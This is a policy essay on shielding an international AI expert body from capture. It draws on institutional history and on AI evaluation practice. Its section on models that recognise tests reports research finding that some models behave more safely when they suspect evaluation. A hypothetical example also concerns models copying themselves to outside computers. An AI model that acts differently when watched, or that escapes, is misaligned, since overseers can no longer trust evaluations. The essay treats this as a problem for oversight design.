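The bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In a report released in September 2021, the firm found that aides to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had pushed the team to change its method in ways that would raise China's score, probably at his direction. Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, and an adviser, Simeon Djankov, had pressed for specific changes to China's data. At the time, the bank was seeking more capital from its members and needed China's support. WilmerHale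 also found improper changes in the 2020 edition that benefited Saudi Arabia. The bank stopped publishing *Doing Business* on the day it released the findings.

Georgieva, who by then headed the IMF, rejected the conclusions about her. She said she had asked staff to check the figures and had never pressed anyone to manipulate them. Shanta Devarajan, who oversaw the report in 2017, said Georgieva had not pressured him. In October 2021 the IMF's executive board reviewed the matter and said the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role. China's foreign ministry called for a thorough investigation.

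The board's statement does not amount to an exoneration, and its members represented governments with views on who should run the IMF. But the published evidence consists largely of staff recollections and internal messages, and an analyst may hear a manager's request for another check differently from how the manager meant it. Whoever pressed for the changes, the team altered a finished ranking when the bank wanted something from the country concerned, and nobody had to threaten or dismiss the analysts.

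An expert body's managers would face a similar temptation if they needed a large state's money or access to its laboratories. They could ask the testers to reconsider the scoring of a bad test result, without having to overturn it themselves.

### What protects members, and what it leaves open

The personal views of an organisation's head can matter too. Between 1983 and 2012, IMF loans agreed under a managing director from the political left had fewer and less strict conditions, other things being equal, particularly on labour markets. A government may therefore get most of what it wants by choosing the right head at the start.

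| Lever | Example | Matching protection | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | US candidates for IPCC chair, 2002 | Several nominating bodies and published qualifications | States can agree on pliable candidates |
| Reappointment | Chang at the WTO, 2016 | One long term, with no second | Members may still want a job afterwards |
| Dismissal | Bustani at the OPCW, 2002 | Dismissal only for serious cause, after a tribunal agrees | The state can leave or stop paying |
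| Vacancy | WTO Appellate Body, 2017–2020 | Members stay until replaced | A state that likes the current members can block new ones |
| Pressure on management | *Doing Business*, 2017 (disputed) | Testers sign their findings, and later changes are public | Informal pressure before anyone signs |

A single long term gives members no hope of reappointment and slows down a government that wants to fill the body with allies. Suppose the 15 members each served nine years, with one or two seats changing every year. Even a party that controlled every appointment for four years would fill only six or seven seats, which is too few to provide the ten votes needed for a restart but enough to block one. Twelve-year terms would limit the party to five seats, too few to do either. But some members would then have learned the field more than a decade earlier, and knowledge of AI goes out of date much faster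 than that. A compromise might keep the nine-year terms and let outside specialists brief members on new methods.

The rule on dismissal has to protect members before they lose their seats. Bustani won his case but was still out of office, and an expert removed a week before a resumption vote would miss that vote even if she won her case a year later. A member should therefore keep her seat and vote until the tribunal rules, except perhaps in a case of suspected bribery, where the tribunal could suspend her for a few weeks. The founding treaty should also state that the tribunal has jurisdiction. The OPCW had no explicit clause covering its head and argued for much of the case that no tribunal could hear it. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had put such a clause in its head's contract in 1999.

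Vacancies are a harder problem because their effect depends on the voting rule. If a restart always needs ten votes, a state that wants to prolong the halt can refuse to fill seats. With nine-year terms, six seats would be empty in less than four years, and no restart could pass after that. If a restart needs two-thirds of the members still serving, a state that wants to resume training can gain by blocking replacements for sceptics who leave. With nine members left, six votes would be enough.

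Judges of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, stay in office after their terms end until they are replaced. If the expert body copied this rule, seats would not fall empty when terms ended, but a state happy with the current members could keep them for years by rejecting every successor. The rule would work better with a deadline. If governments had not agreed on a successor within, for example, six months, an outside appointer could draw one by lot from a list the governments had approved earlier. A state that stalled would then lose its say in the choice, so it would have a reason to agree.

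### The case for political control

Some of these protections would also make a bad expert hard to remove. Governments would be asking a small group of unelected people to decide whether a technology that could be very dangerous, or very useful, may go forward. A head who manages money badly or loses the trust of half the members can do damage before the term ends, and the OPCW made roughly that argument about Bustani. *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the judgment, notes that the head of an international organisation is more than an employee, so the ordinary law of unfair dismissal does not suit the role well.

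The US Supreme Court recently adopted a similar argument as law for American agencies. Since 1914 Congress had let presidents remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, giving as his only reason that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine justices ruled that the restriction was unconstitutional and overruled what remained of a 1935 decision that had protected such commissioners.

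Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that voters can hold a president responsible for how officials carry out the law only if he can remove those officials. Quoting Alexander Hamilton, he wrote that spreading power among many hands "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". The majority also doubted that independence produces neutral expertise, because officials independent of the president often come to depend more on Congress. Similarly, an international expert body that no government could influence might come to depend on the developers who supply its evidence, or on a committed camp that supplies its staff.

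The Supreme Court's ruling reaches well beyond one agency. It overturned a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to shield members of certain independent agencies from dismissal at will, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* (2026). The majority left open whether the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is different. Justice Sotomayor, for the three dissenters, called the new ruling "grievously wrong" and said it would let a president defy laws he is supposed to carry out, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

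Accountability does not require the power to dismiss experts. Governments could keep the right to reject the expert body's finding, by a recorded vote and with published reasons, but have no power over its members. Voters would then see that the government had overruled the experts. Dismissal hides the government's role, because the next finding is still issued in experts' names and looks like science. After the US health secretary removed all 17 members of a federal vaccine committee in June 2025, later advice still came from a committee with the same name.

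This arrangement also has risks, because a government that has to overrule its experts in public may prefer to weaken them quietly. In Stone's account, a powerful state that cannot easily get its way may leave. An override that is available but embarrassing to use seems a reasonable compromise, since it gives a large state an alternative to emptying the body's seats or leaving.

### Experts on loan from a government

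The ruling in *Slaughter* concerns officials who exercise the US president's power, so it should not affect people whom an international body employs directly. Many international bodies also use national experts on secondment, whose governments lend them for a few years and who expect to return to their old jobs. The justices did not discuss secondment. The body's rules can protect a seconded expert's position there, but not the job at home.

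Gillian Metzger, a legal scholar, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for the civil service rules that protect ordinary federal workers, although other precedents still do. If later courts took that language literally, a US government scientist on loan to the expert body could lose her government job because of a vote she cast there. This is untested, and the more immediate effect may be on senior officials. If the head of an American testing agency also sat on the expert body, the president could almost certainly dismiss them from the agency at will.

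The problem also occurs outside the United States. Meng Hongwei was president of Interpol, the international police organisation, while also serving as a vice-minister in China's government. He disappeared on a trip to China in September 2018, and Interpol soon received his resignation. A Chinese court later jailed him for bribery. The charges may have been sound, but no Interpol rule could have protected him from the Chinese government, which also employed him.

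Rules against taking orders do not solve this. The chemical weapons treaty forbids the OPCW's head and staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, but a seconded expert could obey that rule and still know what her ministry hopes to hear. It is safer to let governments lend staff for technical work but require voting members, and whoever signs the test results, to resign their government posts before they start.

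That would leave them with few places to work afterwards, particularly if the expert body also banned them from working for developers. An AI specialist who could return neither to her ministry nor to industry would be left with universities, charities or retirement. The body could pay members for several years after they leave, provided they took no job with a developer or a government's AI programme. Without such pay, it would mostly attract people near the end of their careers, who have less to fear from their governments but often haven't done the practical work of training models for some time.

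## Who decides what the experts are asked and what they get to see?

An expert whom no government can dismiss and who owes nobody a favour can still reach the wrong decision if someone else chooses the question or withholds the results. Rules on jobs, money and tenure do little about this, because the members may be honest. Agenda-setting was the channel of influence that came up most often in Wei and colleagues' 2024 interviews with AI policy specialists.

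### The same results, opposite decisions

Suppose a developer asks the expert body to approve one large training run. The developer's evidence comes from a smaller model that it trained before the halt. Testers gave that model 300 chances to copy itself to an outside computer against its instructions, and it took none of them. A rival's model took six of its 300 chances. Every member of the expert body accepts these figures.

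If the panel must decide whether the model is safe, and the treaty defines safe as fewer than one escape in 10,000 chances, 300 trials without an escape are far too few to show it. A model that escapes once in every 100 chances would get through 300 trials without an escape about 5% of the time, so the record is good evidence only against escape rates above 1 in 100. The panel would need about 30,000 clean trials to be equally sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

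If the question in the treaty is whether the model is safer than the rival's, the same evidence looks strong. The chance that all six escapes came from the rival's model would be only 1 in 64 if the two were equally likely to escape. If the question is whether anyone has shown that the model is dangerous, the answer is no.

The burden of proof or a deadline can reverse the answer even when the question stays the same. If the 300 trials took two weeks, 30,000 would take nearly four years at the same pace, and a panel with 90 days to answer could not finish them.

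| Question | Who must prove it | Result | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the escape rate below 1 in 10,000? | Developer must show that it is | Not shown | Stays halted |
| Is the escape rate below 1 in 10,000? | Objectors must show that it is not | Not shown | Resumes |
| Is the model safer than the rival's? | Developer | Shown | Resumes |
| Has anyone proved a danger? | Objectors | Not shown | Resumes |
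| Is the rate below 1 in 10,000? Answer due in 90 days | Developer, and the halt continues without an answer | No answer in time | Stays halted |
| Is the rate below 1 in 10,000? Answer due in 90 days | Developer, and the halt lapses without an answer | No answer in time | Resumes |

A party that wanted to prolong the halt could use the same methods. If it raised the standard to one escape in a million, the developer would need about three million clean trials, which would take almost 400 years at that pace.

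The most tempting of these questions is probably how a system compares with a rival's, because it sounds modest. OpenAI gave itself a similar option in April 2025, when it said in its safety rules that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. A company has a case for this if it expects its rival's system to be in use anyway. The case is much weaker during a halt, because the rival cannot train a new model either, and a comparative test would let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone.

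None of these questions covers whether a result from the smaller model will hold for the larger one. A panel that could answer only the questions it was given might never discuss this.

### How governments edit climate science

Governments elect the IPCC's chair and also control the start and end of its work. They first decide whether to produce a report, when it is due and what its outline will contain, including chapter titles and the points to cover. According to *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022), some governments have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" at this stage because oil-producing countries wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change. Scientists then draft the report on their own, and governments comment on the drafts.

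At the end of an IPCC assessment, government delegates go line by line through the summary for policymakers, the short version that gets most of the attention. The session usually lasts a week, and the authors sit on a podium and answer objections. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it. Delegates generally cannot change a sentence without the authors' consent, because the IPCC would face severe criticism if they did, but they can agree among themselves to delete it.

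The authors also have some power. John Broome, a philosopher who worked on the 2014 reports, recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. After the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became more cooperative, and the two sides settled the matter the next day.

Governments give the much longer underlying report a lighter check, which the IPCC calls acceptance, and do not debate it line by line. According to the IPCC (2024), the only substantive changes allowed afterwards are those needed to keep the report consistent with the approved summary, and the panel has to list them in writing. Governments' edits to the summary can therefore lead to changes in the scientific report.

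Katharine Mach and colleagues measured how much governments change IPCC summaries by comparing the drafts and final texts of eight from 2007 and 2014. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* reported that most came out longer, clearer and with more examples. The researchers put the growth at 17% to 53%. But in a handful of cases, large blocks of politically sensitive material were cut. One of the researchers, Chris Field, had co-chaired part of the 2014 assessment and had reason to want the process to look good, although that would not change a word count. The exceptions matter more here than the averages, because a government that wants to protect itself needs to remove only the passage that hurts it.

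The deletions in the 2014 summary on cutting emissions fit that description. Delegates fought over a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, while the same governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. Some authors complained that the text had become a summary by policymakers rather than for them. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the group, rejected the charge in PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, saying that the summaries rested firmly on the science, though he would have liked more agreement on how to evaluate past policies.

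Other contested findings survived. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions, the basis for the idea that the world has a fixed carbon budget. *Changing climate change* describes this as one of the most controversial topics of the session and says that, according to reports from the meeting, delegates approved it last. The chapter's authors had heard rumours of resistance and prepared the chapter to withstand it. Scientific American's *Spot the Differences in New IPCC Report* reports that Thomas Stocker, a co-chair of the IPCC report, said the changes to the summary were mostly attempts at clearer wording and did not change its essence.

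An omission would do more harm in a resumption decision than in an IPCC summary. If a graph is left out of the IPCC's summary, readers can still look for the evidence in the chapters, and governments rarely act on a single sentence. A finding that training may resume might be two pages long and depend on one condition, for example that the developer keeps the model's weights in a guarded facility. If governments deleted that condition, they would change the decision while still claiming the experts' support for it.

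Supporters of line-by-line approval argue that it gives governments shared ownership of the findings, so they cannot easily dispute them later. De Pryck and Hulme think it is one of the main reasons policymakers regard the IPCC as legitimate. Still, in 2018 the United States approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, then stated on record that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. An expert body could get much of the same benefit by letting governments question the experts in public, and avoid most of the danger by publishing the full finding before any government could negotiate over it.

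### How tobacco companies worked on the World Health Organization

IPCC delegates argue in front of the authors, but tobacco companies tried secretly for years to change what WHO worked on. Their plans came to light only because US lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal papers. In 1999 the head of WHO, Gro Harlem Brundtland, asked a committee of outside experts to search those papers.

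WHO's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000) reports that in November 1988 senior executives of Philip Morris met in Boca Raton, Florida, and drew up a plan against 26 threats to their business, with WHO's tobacco programme first. Part of the plan concerned the priorities of WHO's regional offices. Other company papers contained proposals to change the priorities and budget of WHO's cancer research agency and to persuade the Pan American Health Organization to take tobacco off its list of priorities for the year.

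The tobacco companies rarely argued about whether smoking was harmful. They told developing countries that tobacco control was a rich-world concern, and lobbied those countries' delegates through a growers' association that served as a front. They encouraged the UN's food and agriculture agency to stress what tobacco was worth to farmers. Some of their paid consultants held positions at WHO while working for the companies. When the cancer agency studied whether passive smoking causes lung cancer, the companies spent millions of dollars trying to stop the study or influence its results, and used consultants to hide their involvement.

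The evidence of the companies' intent is unusually good because it comes from their own planning documents. The evidence of effect is weaker. The committee concluded that some of the strategies influenced WHO's activities and others did not, and it could not tell what several had achieved. It thought it reasonable to believe that the companies had caused significant harm, but it inferred this from the number of attempts it found. WHO had also commissioned this inquiry into its own opponents. One company told CBS News that it did not understand what the committee hoped to achieve and that it wanted to end the hostility between itself and regulators.

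The committee made 58 recommendations. According to WHO's *Tobacco control* (2001), the organisation began to require prospective experts, consultants and advisers to sign a declaration of interests before it appointed them. The declaration might have revealed which consultants the companies were paying, if they answered truthfully, but it would not have revealed that a delegate had heard the companies' case from a growers' association.

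A developer that wanted training to resume could copy most of this without breaking any rule. It could pay for an association of small AI firms to ask the expert body to deal with exemptions first, or encourage a UN development agency to call the halt unfair to poor countries. Those arguments might be sincere, and even correct, so the body would do better to require anyone who proposes a question to disclose their funders than to refuse to hear from interested parties.

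### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

Even a panel that chooses its own questions needs evidence to answer them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new aircraft are safe, but it lets some manufacturers' employees check compliance on its behalf while they stay on the company's payroll. The FAA could hardly employ enough engineers who know every new design in detail, and the arrangement had a good record. The international panel that later reviewed the 737 MAX noted that the United States had lost only one airline passenger in an accident in more than ten years.

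The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these could push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. Investigators suspected that MCAS had acted on data from a single faulty sensor, according to DW. The FAA (2021) listed the reliance on one sensor and the software's repeated commands among the safety problems.

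Boeing changed MCAS, part of the 737 MAX's flight control software, while the FAA was assessing the aircraft. It first designed MCAS for certain tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and allowed it to move the aircraft's horizontal tail about four times as far. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, described this as a change from a "relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system" and asked whether poor communication had contributed to the failure to consider the consequences. Shepardson and Freed (2019), in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, reported from the same review that the documents that reached the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function.

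The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the revised software, but that key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, describes information the FAA lacked. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not give the FAA this result, and its safety case assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Boeing also learned in 2017 that an alert meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, but it told the FAA only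 after the first crash.

Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 got the FAA to agree to leave the MCAS software out of the pilots' manual. After he discovered that MCAS also worked at low speeds, he told a colleague in a private message that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing accepted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

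The House staff blamed "regulatory capture", while the international panel was milder. AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the panel's view that delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA stays involved. But the panel found that the FAA had been too little involved and knew too little about what MCAS did, and AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that it cited "undue pressures" on people in the process. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who did delegated work for the FAA reported feeling some undue pressure.

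Carpenter and Moss would probably not count a misled regulator as a captured one, since nobody had to bias its judgment, but passengers face the same danger either way. Missing information was only part of the problem. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months later.

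The FAA approved a design that had changed, and become more dangerous, since its engineers assessed it. This part of the history is the most relevant to AI because a model is far easier to change than an aircraft design. The developer may continue training it, connect it to new tools or remove a safeguard, often within days. The expert body's approval should therefore cover one described training run and lapse if the developer changes anything on an agreed list.

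### Developers' own yardsticks

Outsiders judge AI developers largely with tools the developers made. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each set their own thresholds for dangerous capability and report whether their models have reached them. Developers also write or pay for many of the benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. In January 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to much of it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but researchers looking at its score had no way to check whether it had.

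Selective reporting is harder to spot than false reporting. Researchers studying LMArena, a popular public ranking of chatbots, found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models there before it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. The site's rules allowed this, and a chatbot ranking has little to do with safety, but the method would work equally well on a safety test. Suppose a dangerous model fails a certain test nine times out of ten, and the developer runs 20 independent variations of the test. There is an 88% chance that the model will pass at least one, and the developer could submit that result without making a false statement.

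Independent testers depend on the developers too. Hatheway (2026) points out in the opinion article *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that METR gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic and computing credits from laboratories it works with. Groups without such relationships often cannot get full access to models or training data. Hatheway says that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands and that almost 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into industry. The US government's testing centre works through voluntary agreements with the developers, and the UN's scientific panel on AI relies heavily on evidence that developers produce.

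### What 249 coded instances can show

Birhane and colleagues counted 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles, and that count depends heavily on how they chose the articles. Twenty-five came from a private forum where researchers shared stories, and the original set was deliberately about regulation and efforts to shape public debate about it. They sampled the other 75, all Reuters articles, from a systematic search.

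Birhane and colleagues found lobbying in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door in 24% compared with 5%. A researcher's conclusion about how common lobbying is would therefore depend on which set they used.

The coding also involved a lot of judgment. Two team members read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. This is a reasonable method, but another team might well have ended up with a total far from 249.

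Birhane and colleagues describe their study as descriptive and do not claim that any of the mechanisms changed a regulation. It shows which tactics appear in public reporting and which arguments accompany them. The most common argument, found in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. An expert body could use their list of mechanisms to decide which contacts and payments its members should record.

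The larger weakness is that the method can find only what reporters know. Someone who counted news stories about WHO in 1989 would have found little trace of the Boca Raton plan, because the companies kept it secret and the documents came out only years later. So a low count of stories about private influence on a technical panel would be weak evidence that there was none.

### Models that recognise a test

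Evidence from 2025 and 2026 casts doubt on the assumption, made so far, that an honest test of a model measures how it will behave afterwards. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several leading models 1,000 records of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rank a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

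Models' ability to tell when they are being tested matters mainly if it changes how they behave. In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information, and the rate of these in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be taking a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model knowing it was being tested.

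Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model said it might be in a test in about 13% of the conversations in one set of automated tests. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that recognition, the model behaved worse in some cases. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting this about its own product, and the model still behaved fairly well compared with its predecessors. The size of the effect also varied with which signals the researchers suppressed, so a panel could not use it to reliably correct other results.

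By early 2026, Apollo Research had declined to give a formal assessment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's own account of the testing. Apollo saw no serious misbehaviour, but it did not think the results were good evidence either way because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

A model may behave more carefully in tests than in use even if it isn't scheming and its developer is honest. It may simply have learned from millions of examples that tests look artificial and reward careful behaviour. In the closest industrial parallel, which did involve dishonesty, Volkswagen wrote software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. University researchers exposed the gap by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

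The expert body could therefore learn little from the 300 clean trials in the example, even if the results were accurate. If the model had recognised the trials as tests, 30,000 of them might be no better, because more trials reduce the error from chance but not the error from a model behaving differently when nobody is testing it.

### What would help

The body's founding treaty should set the question the experts must answer, the burden of proof and the effect of a missed deadline before any developer applies. Governments would then negotiate these rules without knowing whose application they would help. The standard would need revision as testing improved, but a new standard would apply only to later applications, so nobody could change it to influence a review already under way.

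The expert body also needs the power to open questions itself. Governments in the IPCC can keep a topic out of a report's outline, which leaves its authors less room to raise it. If any four of the expert body's 15 members could put a question on the agenda, with money reserved for testing it, neither a government nor a majority of the panel could block it. But four members could also use this power to delay every approval with new questions. A limit of one or two such questions per application would reduce that risk but not remove it.

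Independent replication is most useful against false or selective reports and least useful against a model that recognises tests, because a second team that repeats the same trials will probably get the same falsely reassuring result. The second team should use different methods, such as tests built from records of real use or examination of the model's internal signals. Records of ordinary use would be plentiful even during a halt, and some could show how a model behaves when it has no reason to suspect a test. They also contain customers' private conversations, so the testers would need strict limits on what they could read and copy. The body would need its own computers and the right to test a model with its safeguards removed, or the developer would still decide what the second team could find.

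Publishing the body's reasons and dissents makes it harder to quietly delete an awkward finding. Government delegates at the IPCC dislike having their names attached to objections, which suggests that publicity affects them somewhat. But dissents also let an industry publish its case with official backing. In the 1990s Canada set up two expert committees on making cigarettes less harmful and let tobacco company scientists sit on them. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* describes how the committees printed those members' minority opinions directly below the majority conclusions, where they challenged widely accepted facts. The better protection is to keep company employees off the panel and publish every dissent with its evidence and the dissenter's financial interests. Detailed test questions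 should stay secret until the body has finished using them, since a developer could otherwise train its next model to pass them.

A duty to disclose adverse results would have covered Boeing's simulator test and the broken alert. For AI developers, the duty should cover every relevant test, including abandoned ones. The simplest way to check compliance is to require developers to register each safety test with the body before running it, so that any missing results would be obvious. Protecting employees who report hidden tests would also help, because the body can't ask for the results of a test it doesn't know about. If a developer broke the duty, the body could cancel the developer's approval and refuse its new applications for a time.

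A duty to disclose has two weaknesses. Knowledge may be scattered inside a company, so nobody sees the whole danger. According to House investigators, Boeing's chief engineer for the 737 MAX approved MCAS without fully understanding it. A company that must report bad news may also stop looking for it. That temptation is weaker if the developer has to prove safety, because a test it never ran leaves a gap in its case. If objectors have to prove danger, the developer is better off not knowing, and the duty could make it test less.

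## Could a committed camp take the body over?

An expert body could be unable to reach one of the two possible answers if enough of its members had made up their minds before they joined, even when the members could see every test result, owned no shares and had secure seats.

### How conviction differs from money

A developer that buys experts' silence has to pay for each result they hide. A committed camp member needs no payment, votes the same way every time, can explain her votes in public, and keeps her view after her term ends. Cultural capture, as Kwak describes it, also works without payment, but his regulators absorb the industry's outlook from the people around them, while a camp member already has her outlook when she arrives.

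Conflict-of-interest rules cover payments and jobs. A member who has argued for ten years that advanced AI will kill everyone can truthfully declare that she has neither. Recusal does not help, because her view bears on every application and she would have to stand aside from all of them. Kalkar and colleagues think disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. An oath to serve the public would change nothing, since she believes she already does.

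A camp can also win a veto by chance. Suppose governments filled the 15 seats by drawing at random from all qualified specialists, and some of those specialists would vote the same way whatever the evidence. The table shows the chance that they would get the six seats needed to block a restart or the ten needed to force one.

| Share of specialists with the fixed view | Chance that they get six or more seats | Chance that they get ten or more seats |
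|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| 30% | 28% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 60% | 3% |
| 50% | 85% | 15% |

If the halt lapsed by default, the six-seat column would apply to a camp in favour of AI.

People with sincere convictions and people with money at stake can also support the same policy. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists supplied a moral argument, and the bootleggers got a day without legal competition. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this to AI, casting people who fear catastrophe as the Baptists and companies that want protection from competitors as the bootleggers. The idea fits his own side equally well, since many people sincerely believe that faster AI will save lives and others have a financial stake in AI companies.

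### When like-minded experts help

Political scientists have a more favourable account of experts who share a cause. In a 1992 article, Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. He thought such networks helped governments cooperate, because ministers facing a technical problem often do not know what is in their country's interest, and experts who agree across borders can tell them. One of his cases was the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

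His critics thought this made the experts sound too detached. James Sebenius argued in the same journal issue that a network with a policy aim behaves like any other coalition and has to outbargain its opponents. Karen Litfin's 1994 book on the ozone negotiations described how people presented uncertain findings in ways that favoured precaution. When governments signed the protocol, scientists had not yet established that the chemicals caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They soon did, so the case provides little evidence about what happens when a like-minded network is wrong.

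Haas expected an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined its beliefs about causes, and an interest group to carry on. This is the most useful difference between the two, but nobody can observe it until such evidence appears.

Governments that oppose frontier AI itself could reject an expert body's finding that training is safe to resume. Something similar happened with whaling. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling, partly because scientists could not agree on safe catches. Its scientific committee then developed a method for setting safe catches and unanimously recommended it. The commission declined to adopt the method in 1993, and the committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. Many member governments objected to killing any whales, so a method for setting safe catches did not address their objection.

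### The charge against the safety camp

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the most important risks to prevent. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, was backing a programme that paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Defenders of such programmes say that Congress had little AI expertise and that hardly anyone else would pay for it.

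In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and blamed it for a wave of state regulation. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California law it had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

A commentator on the conservative website Hot Air went much further in December 2026, claiming that Anthropic, its investors and effective altruists control the institutions that would audit every American developer, and that Amodei wants a law making their services compulsory. He cites no document showing such control, and part of his article is gossip about private lives.

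Some of the links between Anthropic and the funders and advocates of AI safety are real. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had led its first large funding round. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a ban on superintelligence. Anthropic announced in 2022 that Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist and later convicted of fraud, had led its second round. His bankrupt company's estate sold that stake in 2024. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that Holden Karnofsky, who then ran it, was engaged to Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded groups that study and test AI safety.

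These facts show overlapping financial ties and friendships, but not control. Apollo Research refused to give Claude Opus 4.6 a formal assessment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic's friends approve whatever it makes. Accenture, Anthropic's partner for embedded evaluation, is outside the movement but sells services built on Claude, so its financial interest is the more obvious worry.

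Researchers who support outside evaluation make a more careful version of the charge. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff. They cite a September 2026 analysis by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, which found that evaluators and company employees often share social networks and ideas about AI risk. This could produce a "monoculture" that weakens scrutiny. All four researchers have a stake in the argument, since they belong to a foundation that promotes independent evaluation and want the field to pay more attention to everyday harms. The concern is still reasonable, because people who think alike may all overlook the same danger.

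The safety camp is also divided on whether training should resume. Zvi Mowshowitz worries about catastrophe at least as much as Amodei does, and in his newsletter, thezvi, he calls Anthropic's idea of responsible practice "woefully inadequate". Amodei opposes a pause, so if both men sat on the body, their votes on a restart would probably cancel out.

### The charge against the acceleration camp

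Critics of the Trump administration make a similar charge about investors and advocates of rapid development. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that Sacks, a venture capitalist, held 708 technology investments while he helped set AI policy, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money. White House waivers allowed him to work on AI and cryptocurrency while keeping some holdings. According to one waiver, he and his firm had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related investments.

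Another White House adviser on AI, Sriram Krishnan, came from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm Andreessen co-founded. Andreessen said in late 2024 that he had spent about half his time since the election at Trump's Florida home, trying to help the incoming administration. Supporters of these appointments reply that officials need to understand the industry, that the United States must stay ahead of China, and that voters chose the president who made the appointments.

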